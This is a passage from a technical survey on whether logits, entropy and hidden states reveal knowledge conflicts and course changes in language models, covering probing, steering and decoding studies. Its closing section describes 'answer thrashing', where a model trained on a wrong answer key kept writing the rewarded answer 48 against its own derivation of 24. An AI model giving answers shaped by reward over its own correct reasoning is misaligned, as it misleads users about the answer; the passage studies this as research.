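These centred logits can capture much of what LogTokU is meant to measure. Suppose two prompts each have two answers with probabilities of about 0.5. The average log-probability across the vocabulary is −16 on the first prompt and −22 on the second, so the answers are 15.3 above the average on the first and 21.3 above it on the second. The entropy is nearly the same for both prompts, but the answers to the second stand out much more from the rest of the vocabulary.

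This height may not reflect evidence. Like the entropy, it changes when an entropy neuron rescales the logits, and it depends heavily on tokens the model would never produce. But it has a fixed meaning in terms of the model's output, which a raw logit lacks, and it stays the same if someone centres the unembedding matrix.

The papers on LogTokU, Semantic Energy, black-box distillation and scientific hypotheses don't include centred logits in their main comparisons. A fair test would score the same tokens by raw logit, log-probability and centred logit, using models with different training recipes. If centred logits did as well as raw ones, the advantage of raw logits would not come from the constant that softmax removes. If raw logits still did better, that constant would be worth studying in those models.

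Access to the raw constant adds little, because only people who run the model can read its raw logits, and they can also read the last hidden state. The average logit is $\mu \cdot z$, so a linear probe on that state can already use it.

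## Do logits register a clash between two sources of knowledge?

To test whether logits register a clash, researchers have to create one. They can write a prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training, or train the model on documents that contradict each other and then ask about the disputed fact. In the studies below, entropy stayed near zero for the first kind of clash and rose clearly for the second.

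### Two ways to create a clash

To create a clash between prompt and memory, researchers take a question the model can answer, find a passage containing the answer, and replace the answer with another name. A prompt might read "Lyon is the capital of France. What is the capital of France?" The passage supports "Lyon", but the model learned "Paris" in training.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) tests a clash within a model's memory, using short biographies of invented people. In one biography Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm, and in another the University of Ohfgrgr. The researchers trained a model on both, then gave it the start of the biography, ending with "Their journey into academia led them to University of". The prompt doesn't favour either name, so any disagreement comes from the model's weights.

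### Hidden states register a contradictory passage

Much of the later research on the first kind of clash started from the work of Zhao and colleagues. Besides the Llama 3 8B probes described earlier, which were about 90% accurate, they tested several combinations of models and question sets, with no question appearing in both the training and test data.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Question sets | Best layer (of 32) |
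|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the passage contradicts memory | Llama 3 8B | NQSwap | 14 |
| Whether the passage contradicts memory | Llama 2 7B | NQSwap, Macnoise, ConflictQA | 13–14 |
| Which source the answer will follow | Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B | NQSwap, Macnoise | 16–17 |

The shape of the hidden state also depended on which source the model ultimately followed. Between layers 20 and 30 of Llama 3 8B, a few large entries dominated the vector more strongly when the model followed the passage than when it followed memory. The vector's overall length did not differ noticeably.

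In the follow-up *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model uses such information by changing its hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, to find the features that best predicted which source the model would follow. They then subtracted the features linked to one source and added those linked to the other at the last position of the prompt.

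This edit, applied to layers 13–16 of Llama 3 8B, steered the model towards either source. According to the study's summary, it worked about 15% better than methods that adjust the output logits. So some information in the middle layers influences which source the model follows. But the edited features were the ones that predicted this choice, and the model might not use the signal that a contradiction exists.

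### A clash that barely raises entropy

Real questions make it hard to know exactly what a model has memorised. To avoid this problem, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, invented 1,600 entities, named E000000 to E001599, and gave each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. To create a clash, they put a different code for the same entity in the prompt.

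The outcome depended on the adapter's training. After training on a single question format, the model never gave the memorised code when it clashed with the one in the prompt. With an adapter that changed only the attention pattern, the model copied the prompt's code in 99.5% of clashes. With an adapter in the MLPs, it copied the prompt's code in 59% of clashes and otherwise wrote something that matched neither code.

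After training on 53 question formats, the model with an MLP adapter could recall every code however the question was worded, but it no longer read codes from the prompt at all. When the prompt and memory gave different codes, the model's first digit matched the memorised code about 77% of the time. By the fifth digit, the match rate was close to chance, but the entropy had stayed flat from the first digit to the fifth.

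Liang and colleagues also measured how far the hidden state was from the states associated with memorised facts. For each entity $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several standard phrasings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. The measure for a new prompt $x$ is the distance from its hidden state $h(x)$ to the nearest centre:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

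They take the hidden state just before the model writes the first digit. They call the distance a "margin", but it is unrelated to the margin between the top two tokens. The table shows averages for 450 prompts.

| Prompt | Correct | Entropy | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised entity, familiar format | 100% | 0.000 | 22 |
| Memorised entity, new format | 100% | 0.000 | 35 |
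| Memorised entity, contradictory code in prompt | 32% | 0.111 | 102 |
| Unknown entity | 0% | 0.382 | 133 |
| Unknown entity, code in prompt | 0% | 0.486 | 150 |

The paper defines entropy in bits, so an even split between two digits would score 1. The clash raised the average slightly, from 0.000 to 0.111, so the paper's claim that it leaves entropy unchanged is a little too strong. Still, most of these prompts led to wrong answers, and the average entropy was far below 1.

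Distance separated correct answers from wrong ones slightly better than entropy did overall (AUROC 0.993 versus 0.968). The difference matters more if every invented code has to be caught. About 13% of the answers about unknown entities had almost no entropy, so an entropy threshold strict enough to catch them all would also reject 99.5% of correct recalls, while a distance threshold that caught them all would reject none.

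Neither measure detects the clash well. Within the contradictory prompts, no measurement at the first digit predicted well whether the model would answer correctly (all AUROCs were below 0.75). In 96% of these prompts, the nearest centre belonged to the entity in the question, because the model had memorised that entity. The distance of 102 is much larger than 22, but the contradictory prompts also contained an extra code, which could explain the difference. Ruling this out would require prompts with a code that agreed with what the model had memorised, and the 450 prompts included none.

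Later digits may reveal more. Liang and colleagues compared the hidden states during a clash with two references, one for recall from memory and one for the same prompt with the adapter switched off. With the single-format MLP adapter, the states began slightly closer to the memory reference and moved towards the prompt reference by the fourth and fifth digits. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) points to a similar limit for ordinary errors. It reports correct and false answers that began from the same hidden state and separated when the model sampled its first token, so no measurement before that token could have told them apart.

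### What the distance measure needs to know in advance

Calculating the distance requires already having a list of facts that the model has memorised and a centre for each. This makes part of the success in the synthetic task unsurprising, because anyone with the list of 1,600 entities could tell whether an entity was unknown by looking up its name.

The same problem affects the most striking result on ordinary facts. Liang and colleagues asked the unmodified Qwen model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. They built centres from those 149 facts and then measured the distance for all 196. Distance separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.622 for entropy. But the correct answers were bound to score well, because every correctly answered question had a centre made from its own fact and no wrongly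 answered question did.

A fairer test used centres from the capital questions alone. For questions about languages, the AUROC for distance fell to 0.171, so wrong answers tended to be closer to a centre than right ones, while entropy separated the two perfectly. For continents, distance scored 0.528, barely better than guessing. A small network trained on the hidden states of capital questions to estimate distance scored 0.887 on languages and continents combined, compared with 0.670 for entropy. This result is better evidence that hidden states contain a general sign of whether the model can recall a fact.

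The measure also depends on how the model learned its facts. With 1,600 entities and a single question format, the distance for an MLP adapter had an AUROC of 0.434. Varied training apparently brings the hidden states for different phrasings of a fact closer together, and the centres are of little use without such training.

Liang and colleagues say the unembedding step erases information that the hidden state contains. This is too strong for a measurement at the final layer, because one could reconstruct the normalised states from the full set of log-probabilities and calculate the distances between them. Most of the loss comes from reducing those log-probabilities to one entropy value.

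### Confident errors in larger models

Liang and colleagues found that low-entropy errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. They measured this on two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with 12 models of 0.36 to 14 billion parameters. Let $C$ be the share of wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1 nats, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap between the top two logits on wrongly answered questions. Their scaling law is

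$$C = e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$$

Entropy falls below 0.1 nats once the gap between the top two logits exceeds a threshold $c$, which is about 5 in these models. Across a model's wrong answers, the gaps roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a wrong answer's gap exceeds $c$ is about $e^{-c/\bar\Delta}$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean gap across those answers.

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B had an average gap of 0.86 and a threshold of 5.50. The formula predicted that 0.2% of its errors would have such low entropy, and 0.3% did. Qwen2.5-14B had a gap of 3.01 and a threshold of 4.75. The formula predicted 21% for this model, and the observed figure was 20%. Across both question sets, the formula explained 88% of the variation in $C$ on a logarithmic scale.

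Large gaps go with low entropy mostly because of arithmetic. The empirical findings are that the gaps are roughly exponentially distributed and that their average grew with model size within the Qwen 2.5 family. Other factors matter too, since 20% of Mistral 7B's errors on TriviaQA were this confident, compared with only 2.5% of errors by the similarly sized Falcon3-7B.

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but confident errors could still make up a larger share of all answers. On NQ-Open, that share rose from almost zero for the smallest models to about 18% for Qwen2.5-14B.

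The law covers all wrong answers and doesn't separate clashes from missing knowledge. A related test on TriviaQA supports the broader point that hidden states can help identify errors that entropy doesn't. Among the confident errors, entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while linear probes trained on less confident cases reached 0.75. Unlike the distance measure, these probes didn't need a centre for each fact.

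### Contradictory training data raises entropy

Pham and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B on the biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had a second biography with a different university or employer. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on only one biography per person. The invented names all began with different tokens, so the first token identified the answer.

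They calculated the entropy at each layer with the logit lens, which turns an earlier hidden state into logits. In GPT2-XL, the entropy fell similarly for both copies until about layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the copy with them. The three other models followed a similar pattern. The lens may be unreliable at earlier layers, but the difference was still present at the last layer, which gives the model's real output.

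The probabilities show that particular rivals caused the increase, rather than a general flattening of the distribution.

| Model | First trained answer | Second trained answer | First answer, trained without contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The averages alone don't rule out a model that was certain of one answer on half the prompts and certain of the other on the rest, but the higher entropy makes that unlikely to be the full explanation. Rewording the prompt was also enough to make each answer the favourite at least once for 49% of the people in GPT2-XL and 65–69% in the other models.

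High entropy alone doesn't prove that two parts of the model disagreed. If the same text continues with "Uk" in half of the training examples and "Oh" in the other half, the training loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A model could learn this split the same way it learns that a coin lands on heads half the time.

Interventions provide better evidence of opposing contributions. Pham and colleagues looked for attention heads that strongly supported only one of the two answers. Switching off the heads that supported the model's current answer made it give the other one in 67–99% of cases. With contradictory versions of real-world facts, this worked in only 20–51% of cases, and they found fewer such heads, possibly because real names appear in many other contexts during training.

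### How both results can hold

As in the earlier example of opposing components, a clash raises entropy only when the competing answers end up with similar logits. Pham and colleagues' training data contained two equally frequent versions of each disputed fact, which encourages the model to divide its probability between them. Entropy should fall as the frequencies become less balanced. An ideal predictor that had seen one answer nine times as often as the other would have an entropy of 0.33 nats, and at 99 to 1 it would have 0.06. Repeating the experiment with different ratios would test this explanation directly.

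Liang and colleagues taught their model one code per entity and didn't train it on contradictory prompts. Nothing in the training encouraged it to divide its probability between memory and prompt, so one source could dominate. One source can also dominate in ordinary models. Earlier work cited by Zhao and colleagues found that most models follow memory in fewer than 10% of clashes. When Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B without steering, it gave the remembered answer to about 27% of the contradictory NQSwap questions.

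The dominance of one source doesn't explain the codes that matched neither. In one example, the prompt gave E000836 the code 98255, but the model with a single-format MLP adapter wrote 98259, taking all but the last digit from the prompt. A model can be nearly certain of every digit and still combine influences that favor different codes. The clash then appears in the sequence of tokens, while the entropy at each step stays low.

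### Comparing logits with and without the passage

If one source wins outright, a second run without the passage can show what it defeated. Let $p_1$ be the probabilities without the passage and $p_2$ the probabilities with it. The effect of the passage on token $y$ is

$$g(y) = \log p_2(y) - \log p_1(y)$$

Suppose that the model gives these probabilities when we ask for the capital of France:

| Run | Paris | Lyon | Change in log-probability of Lyon |
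|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.98 | 0.001 | – |
| Passage says Lyon, and the passage wins | 0.01 | 0.98 | +6.9 |
| Passage says Lyon, and memory wins | 0.97 | 0.02 | +3.0 |

Each run by itself gives one answer a high probability. In the second row, comparing the runs reveals the clash because the most likely answer changes. In the third, the most likely answer stays the same, but "Lyon" becomes 20 times as likely. This could happen just because the passage contains the word, so a control passage should mention Lyon without calling it the capital. The run without a passage must also clearly favour one answer. If its probabilities were widely spread, the passage may only have supplied missing information.

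An early method built on two runs is COIECD, from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. It tries to identify tokens involved in a clash and strengthen the passage's influence only on those. The score of each token, before a final softmax, is

$$s(y) = \begin{cases} \log p_1(y) + \alpha\,g(y) & \text{if the token is not flagged} \\ \log p_2(y) + \alpha\,g(y) & \text{if it is flagged} \end{cases}$$

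Yuan and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$. An unflagged token then scores $\log p_2(y)$, as in an ordinary run with the passage. A flagged token scores $2\log p_2(y) - \log p_1(y)$, which favours tokens that the passage made more likely. Suppose the passage lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises that of "Lyon" from 0.01 to 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding still chooses "Paris". If the method flags both tokens, it chooses "Lyon", which scores 2.8 against −1.1 for "Paris".

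To decide which tokens to flag, the method is supposed to compare $-\log p_2(y)$ with $H_1$, the entropy of the run without the passage:

$$p_\delta(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(-\log p_2(y) - H_1\bigr)$$

The method flags tokens whose $p_\delta$ is too high or too low. But $H_1$ is the same for every token, so softmax removes it. As written, the test for a clash therefore uses only the run with the passage. At the published setting, it flags the leading tokens when the second most likely token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. This tests the margin between the top two tokens, and would miss both of the outright wins in the table. The method compares the runs only afterwards, when it corrects the flagged tokens.

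The correction gave modest improvements. On Natural Questions, it raised Llama 2 13B's exact-match score from 46.5% to 47.4%. An older method, context-aware decoding, applies the same correction to every token. It did slightly better than COIECD on the questions that Yuan and colleagues labelled as conflicting (40.5% against 39.9%), but worse on the others (67.5% against 72.4%). Both methods take about twice the computation of ordinary decoding.

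Those labels do not reliably identify real clashes. Yuan and colleagues called a question conflicting whenever the model failed to answer it correctly without the passage, which includes questions where the model had no definite answer of its own. They labeled 77% of the questions conflicting for Llama 2 13B and 99% for the weaker OPT-6.7B. Much of the supposed conflict was therefore probably a lack of knowledge.

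A more recent method, JUICE, also uses two runs, but it works inside the model. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention heads can carry information from both memory and the prompt. JUICE saves the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adds scaled copies in the second. When Pham and colleagues used it on the invented biographies, it switched the model to the other trained answer in 84–99% of cases. But the user has to choose which answer to strengthen, so JUICE is better suited to resolving a known clash than to discovering one.

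### Clashes during long reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, a clash between sources may arise hundreds of tokens before its final answer. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models that accept images. They wrote prompts in which the image contradicted the text, or one of the two contradicted the model's memory. A picture of a blue banana, for instance, would contradict the memory that bananas are yellow.

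An objective conflict is present in the input, while an effective conflict affects a particular step of the reasoning. Of about 7,500 reasoning texts, 78–90% contained an effective conflict, depending on the model. The conflicting passages made up only 4–7% of the tokens, so an average over the whole text could hide them.

Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify the hidden state at each token as free of conflict or as showing one of the three kinds of conflict. The signal was strongest in layers 15–22 of the two 7-billion-parameter models and around layer 39 of the 11-billion-parameter one. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 when each marked passage was given its highest token score. Classifying single tokens was much harder. In one test, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others.

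The high scores depend on knowing where each passage begins and ends. A language model marked these passages by reading the finished reasoning, so the labels cover only conflicts visible in the text. A probe could succeed by recognising the meaning of the text, without detecting any hidden disagreement. The three kinds of conflict also came from separately constructed sets of prompts, so differences in style or subject may have helped the probe tell them apart.

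Tang and colleagues tested an intervention that compares logits. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then favours tokens that depend on the original. For contradictions between image and text, it reduced the measured rate of conflict from 0.10 to 0.05 in Ocean-R1 but raised it from 0.03 to 0.15 in Llama-3.2V. Using the hidden-state probe to choose between likely next tokens reduced the rate to 0.04 in Ocean-R1 and left it at 0.03 in Llama-3.2V. The main results don't compare the probe with entropy or the top-two margin on the same tokens, so many of the same passages might have been identifiable from the logits.

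## Can logits show a model changing course while it reasons in writing?

When a model changes its answer partway through its written reasoning, the text doesn't show whether its probabilities moved too. Finding out requires recording the probabilities at every step and separating a change of course from the way they ordinarily vary from one word to the next.

### The instability signal

Chen and colleagues designed a score to detect answers in which a model "loses the thread" partway through. It needs a single run of the model and the top-k log-probabilities at each step, with no access to hidden states. At step $t$, they rescale the probabilities of the listed tokens to sum to one, which gives a distribution $\tilde p_t$. They then compute its entropy $H_t$ and its divergence $D_t$ from the distribution at the previous step:

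$$D_t = \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde p_t,\, \tilde p_{t-1})$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)} \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. A token that appears in only one of the two lists counts as having zero probability in the other. The instability at a step is the sum of the two quantities, and the score for the whole answer is the highest value at any step:

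$$I_t = D_t + \lambda H_t \qquad\qquad S = \max_t I_t$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the main experiments, and Chen and colleagues did not tune it.

To see how one step works, suppose that tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at one step, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at the next. The averages are 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38. B adds nothing to the divergence because its probability has not changed. For either distribution, the other two tokens give

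$$0.67\ln\frac{0.67}{0.38} + 0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.38} \approx 0.25$$

so the divergence is 0.25. The entropy at the second step is 0.83, and the instability is therefore 1.08. If no other step scored higher, 1.08 would be the score for the whole answer.

### How well the signal predicts wrong answers

The first experiments used 300 school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset and recorded the top 50 tokens at each step. With greedy decoding, the AUROC for predicting a wrong answer was 0.68 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.66 for Llama 3.2 1B. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, it was 0.74 for Llama 3.2 1B.

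These figures are less precise than they look. Llama 3.2 1B solved only 12% of the problems with greedy decoding, so its AUROC depends on about 37 correct answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.76. The same model solved 43% in a separate run on the full test set. The 128-token limit on answers may have lowered the 12% figure. The scoring took the last number in the output as the model's answer, so a solution cut off halfway would usually count as wrong even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point.

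Chen and colleagues also tested six models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, first 50 steps only | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687 | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.568 |
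| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.654 |

The second column limits the score to the first 50 steps to check for the effect of answer length. A longer answer has more chances to contain one very uncertain step, and harder problems tend to need longer answers. The limit lowered every AUROC on GSM8K, but all stayed above 0.5, so the signal can give some warning before the answer is complete.

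The HotpotQA results have little to do with changing course. The prompt asked for a short, direct answer, and for five of the six models the AUROC was the same with and without the 50-step limit, so the answers probably seldom exceeded 50 steps. The results show that uncertainty helps predict wrong answers, but plain entropy does too.

The signal reversed on a third test, ReClor, which uses multiple-choice questions to test logical reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning that right answers nearly always had higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to answers that were wrong but stable. But the scoring counted only about eight of the 300 answers (2.7%) as correct, far fewer than guessing should produce, so the answer format and the scoring are at least as likely to be responsible.

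### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues also measure where in an answer instability peaks. If it peaks at step $t^*$ of an answer with $T$ steps, its relative position is $\rho = t^*/T$. They call a peak early if $\rho$ is below 0.25 and late if it is above 0.5. They compared answers with early and late peaks in a sample of 100 GSM8K answers by Llama 3.2 1B, this time using the full vocabulary.

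| Position of the peak | Number of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 57 | 46% |
| Middle | 29 | 35% |
| Late | 14 | 14% |

They suggest that a model whose instability peaks early still has time to recover, which they call corrective instability, while a late peak is destructive because few steps remain. The late group contains only two correct answers, so the size of the accuracy gap is very uncertain. Answers with early peaks were correct more often at all nine pairs of cut-offs they tried, but every comparison used the same 100 answers.

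A late peak necessarily leaves less time before the answer ends, so they repeated the comparison using only the first 50 steps of each answer. Accuracy was 54% when the peak in this window fell in its first quarter, 47% in its second quarter and 28% in its second half. The pattern therefore does not depend only on how near the peak was to the end of the answer.

Whether early peaks involve recovery is harder to establish. An early peak means that no later step scored higher, perhaps because nothing went wrong later. The start of an answer often allows many wordings, so a smooth solution could easily peak there. The comparison also includes all 100 answers, even those with low peaks. Demonstrating recovery would require finding answers in which the model first favoured a wrong result and then abandoned it, and comparing the signal at those points with the signal elsewhere.

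A closer look at the peak step doesn't settle this. In 900 answers by Llama 3.2 1B, the gap between the log-probabilities of the top two tokens fell by an average of 1.82 at the peak in correct answers and 1.05 in wrong ones. Chen and colleagues interpret the sharper fall as a sign of decisive revision. But the fall compares the gap at one word with the gap at the next. In the correct answers, the model was fairly sure of one word and then almost undecided about the next, which could happen without any revision.

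### Is a large divergence a change of mind?

The same problem affects the divergence itself, because consecutive distributions predict different positions in the text. Suppose a model writes "The total is 12". It gives " is" a probability of 0.98 after "The total", and " 12" the same probability after " is". The model is almost certain at both steps, but the two distributions put nearly all their probability on different tokens, so the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69.

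A real change in the model's answer can score much lower. Suppose we interrupt the reasoning at two points and make the model answer immediately. At the first point, it gives 24 a probability of 0.9 and 48 a probability of 0.1. At the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The more likely answer has switched from 24 to 48, but the divergence between the two distributions is only 0.28.

If most steps in fluent text have a divergence near the maximum, adding it to the entropy raises every score by a similar amount and barely changes their order. It can never change a score by much, since

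$$\max_t H_t \;\le\; S \;\le\; \max_t H_t + \ln 2$$

while the entropy of 50 tokens can be as high as 3.9 nats. Chen and colleagues compared the parts of the signal on the 300 GSM8K answers that Llama 3.2 1B wrote with greedy decoding:

| Highest value of | AUROC, whole answer | AUROC, first 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy plus divergence | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Entropy | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Change in entropy from the previous step | 0.563 | 0.544 |
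| Divergence | 0.511 | 0.418 |

Adding divergence to entropy raises the AUROC by 0.007 over the whole answer and by 0.016 over the first 50 steps. With so few correct answers, neither gain is good evidence that divergence helps. Divergence alone is no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal needs both divergence and entropy, but these results support only the need for entropy.

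They noticed that the divergence score barely varied between answers and suggested that truncation to the top k tokens may be the cause. Truncation can make the problem worse, but a longer list would not solve it, because two confident predictions of different words have a divergence near 0.69 even over the full vocabulary.

One of their controls also tests the objection. They shuffled the steps of each answer and recalculated the divergences, so that each distribution was compared with one from an unrelated point in the text. If the original divergences had marked changes of course, shuffling should have destroyed much of the signal, but the AUROC for the whole answer fell only from 0.657 to 0.652.

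Shuffling had a larger effect on the first 50 steps, where the AUROC fell from 0.664 to 0.641. But shuffling also moves later steps into the window and earlier ones out, so the drop may not mean that the order of the predictions matters. In another control, Chen and colleagues calculated each step's instability value with its original divergence, then shuffled only the finished values. The AUROC fell further, to 0.617. The more likely explanation is therefore that uncertainty early in an answer is somewhat more informative than uncertainty at a random point. This gives some support to the idea that timing matters, but not to the idea that divergence detects a change of mind.

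Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that connects the divergence to the hidden state $h$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_t,\,p_{t-1}) \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa^2\sigma^2}{8}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the change in the hidden state, and $\kappa$ depends on the probabilities. The inequality guarantees a certain amount of divergence when the hidden state changes a lot. A detector would need the reverse guarantee, that a large divergence comes from a large change in the hidden state, and the inequality does not provide it. The guarantee is also very weak, because $\kappa$ is roughly as small as the probabilities of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary. Even a strong connection between divergence and hidden-state change would not answer the objection, since the hidden state has to change whenever the model goes on to predict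 a different word.

The signal is therefore best read as a measure of how uncertain the model is at the most uncertain moment in its answer. It takes little compute and predicts errors moderately well in small models. To detect a change of course, the divergence would have to compare predictions of the same thing at different times, as in the interrupted reasoning example.

### Answer thrashing

Some of the most extreme published cases of alternation appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The report describes a behaviour during training that it calls "answer thrashing", in which the model reaches one answer in its reasoning but writes another, comments on the mistake and then makes it again.

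In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its calculations gave 24, but it kept writing 48, and at one point it added "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final response, it derived 24 and then gave the area as 48 in the next sentence.

The correct answer was 24, but the answer key used in training was wrong, and the model had received a higher reward for writing 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with this kind of error, and suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its reasoning. If so, thrashing resembles the conflicts between prompt and memory described earlier, except that the model wrote the passage that contradicts its memory.

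Two analyses of the model's internals support this explanation. Anthropic's researchers built an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, its description included "the standard answer is 48".

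This is good evidence that the model associated the problem with 48 from the start. But both analyses concern a single transcript, and the published account doesn't include a test of whether the model writes 24 when the "say 48" feature is switched off. The analyses also explain only the model's tendency toward 48. The evidence for 24 comes from the written reasoning, so we don't know how strongly the model's internal state supported 24 when it wrote 48.

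Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also thrashed during training. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less frequent in training Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. In most cases, the model recovered and gave the user the right answer. Occasionally it returned an empty answer. Anthropic doesn't expect thrashing to occur at an appreciable rate outside training.

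The new cases also changed the proposed explanation. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes two examples that Anthropic published as images. In one, the model repeatedly wrote "81.0 mW" although its reasoning pointed to 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tried to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A wrong answer key can't easily explain the second mistake, and Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing.

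Memorisation may not be the only cause either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that early prototypes of a safeguard that altered the model's capabilities while it was running caused repeated reasoning failures "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing. Different internal faults can therefore produce similar text, and the text alone may not be enough to tell the faults apart.

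### Emotion features and what they can show

Anthropic also looked for features related to emotion in Opus 4.6, and found that one related to panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. The researchers named these features for the text and situations in which they become active, so the names do not establish that the model feels anything. But the panic and anxiety feature was also active in many other long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of training episodes overall. That is many times the estimated rate of thrashing, so the feature would be a poor detector of it.

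Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 examples. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it was thrashing and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction.

These measurements track an episode closely, but they don't identify its cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 cautions that such representations also respond to the surface meaning of the text. A transcript full of angry remarks about the number 48 could activate them regardless of what produced the number. The "say 48" feature is more useful for explaining the conflict because it favours a specific answer.

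The Opus 4.8 card also includes a transcript in which the model had to decide which local network names its code should accept. It declared its choice final, reopened the question, added ".local" to the list, removed it again and declared the choice final several more times. Anthropic classifies this as sustained uncertainty. The model's stated preference kept changing, unlike its calculation in the triangle problem, which kept giving 24 even though the written answer disagreed.

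### What logits from a thrashing episode could settle

Anthropic has not published token probabilities alongside these accounts. Some of its figures list "top logit effects", but these are the tokens a feature tends to make more likely, not the probabilities the model gave its next token at any step. The evidence for conflict in answer thrashing therefore comes from the text and the internal features. The GSM8K experiments recorded probabilities at every step but did not identify where the reasoning changed course.

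For the triangle problem, the most useful measurement would be the probabilities of 24 and 48 each time the model was about to write the answer. At least three explanations are possible, and they predict different patterns. This table illustrates those patterns with invented probabilities.

| Explanation | 48 at the first attempt | 48 at the third attempt | 48 at the sixth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
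| The memorised answer dominates throughout | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The answers are nearly tied, and sampling picks 48 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 48 begins as an unlucky draw, and the model then copies it | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

With the first pattern, the entropy would be low each time the model wrote 48, and the logits at those steps would look like those of an ordinary confident answer. The reasoning might still have some influence. A second run without the calculation could reveal it, as in the earlier comparison with and without a passage.

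The second pattern would make the conflict visible in a single set of logits. Six wrong draws in a row would have a probability of less than 1%, but thrashing is rare and Anthropic presumably chose a striking example. Greedy decoding would be a simple test, because with these probabilities it would output 24 every time.

The third pattern would point to induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated text. Each time the model writes "The answer is 48", it adds one more example to copy. Copying is unlikely to fully explain the triangle problem, because the "say 48" feature was active before the model had written anything. But it could still make the error harder to stop once it had begun.

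The wording just before the number may also matter. In the transcript, the model sometimes follows "The answer is" with 48 and sometimes, after objecting to its own mistake, with 24. In the final response, it wrote 24 at the end of the derivation and 48 in the statement of the answer. If the reward strengthened 48 mainly as a final answer, the probability of 48 should be much higher in the statement of the answer than at the end of the derivation.

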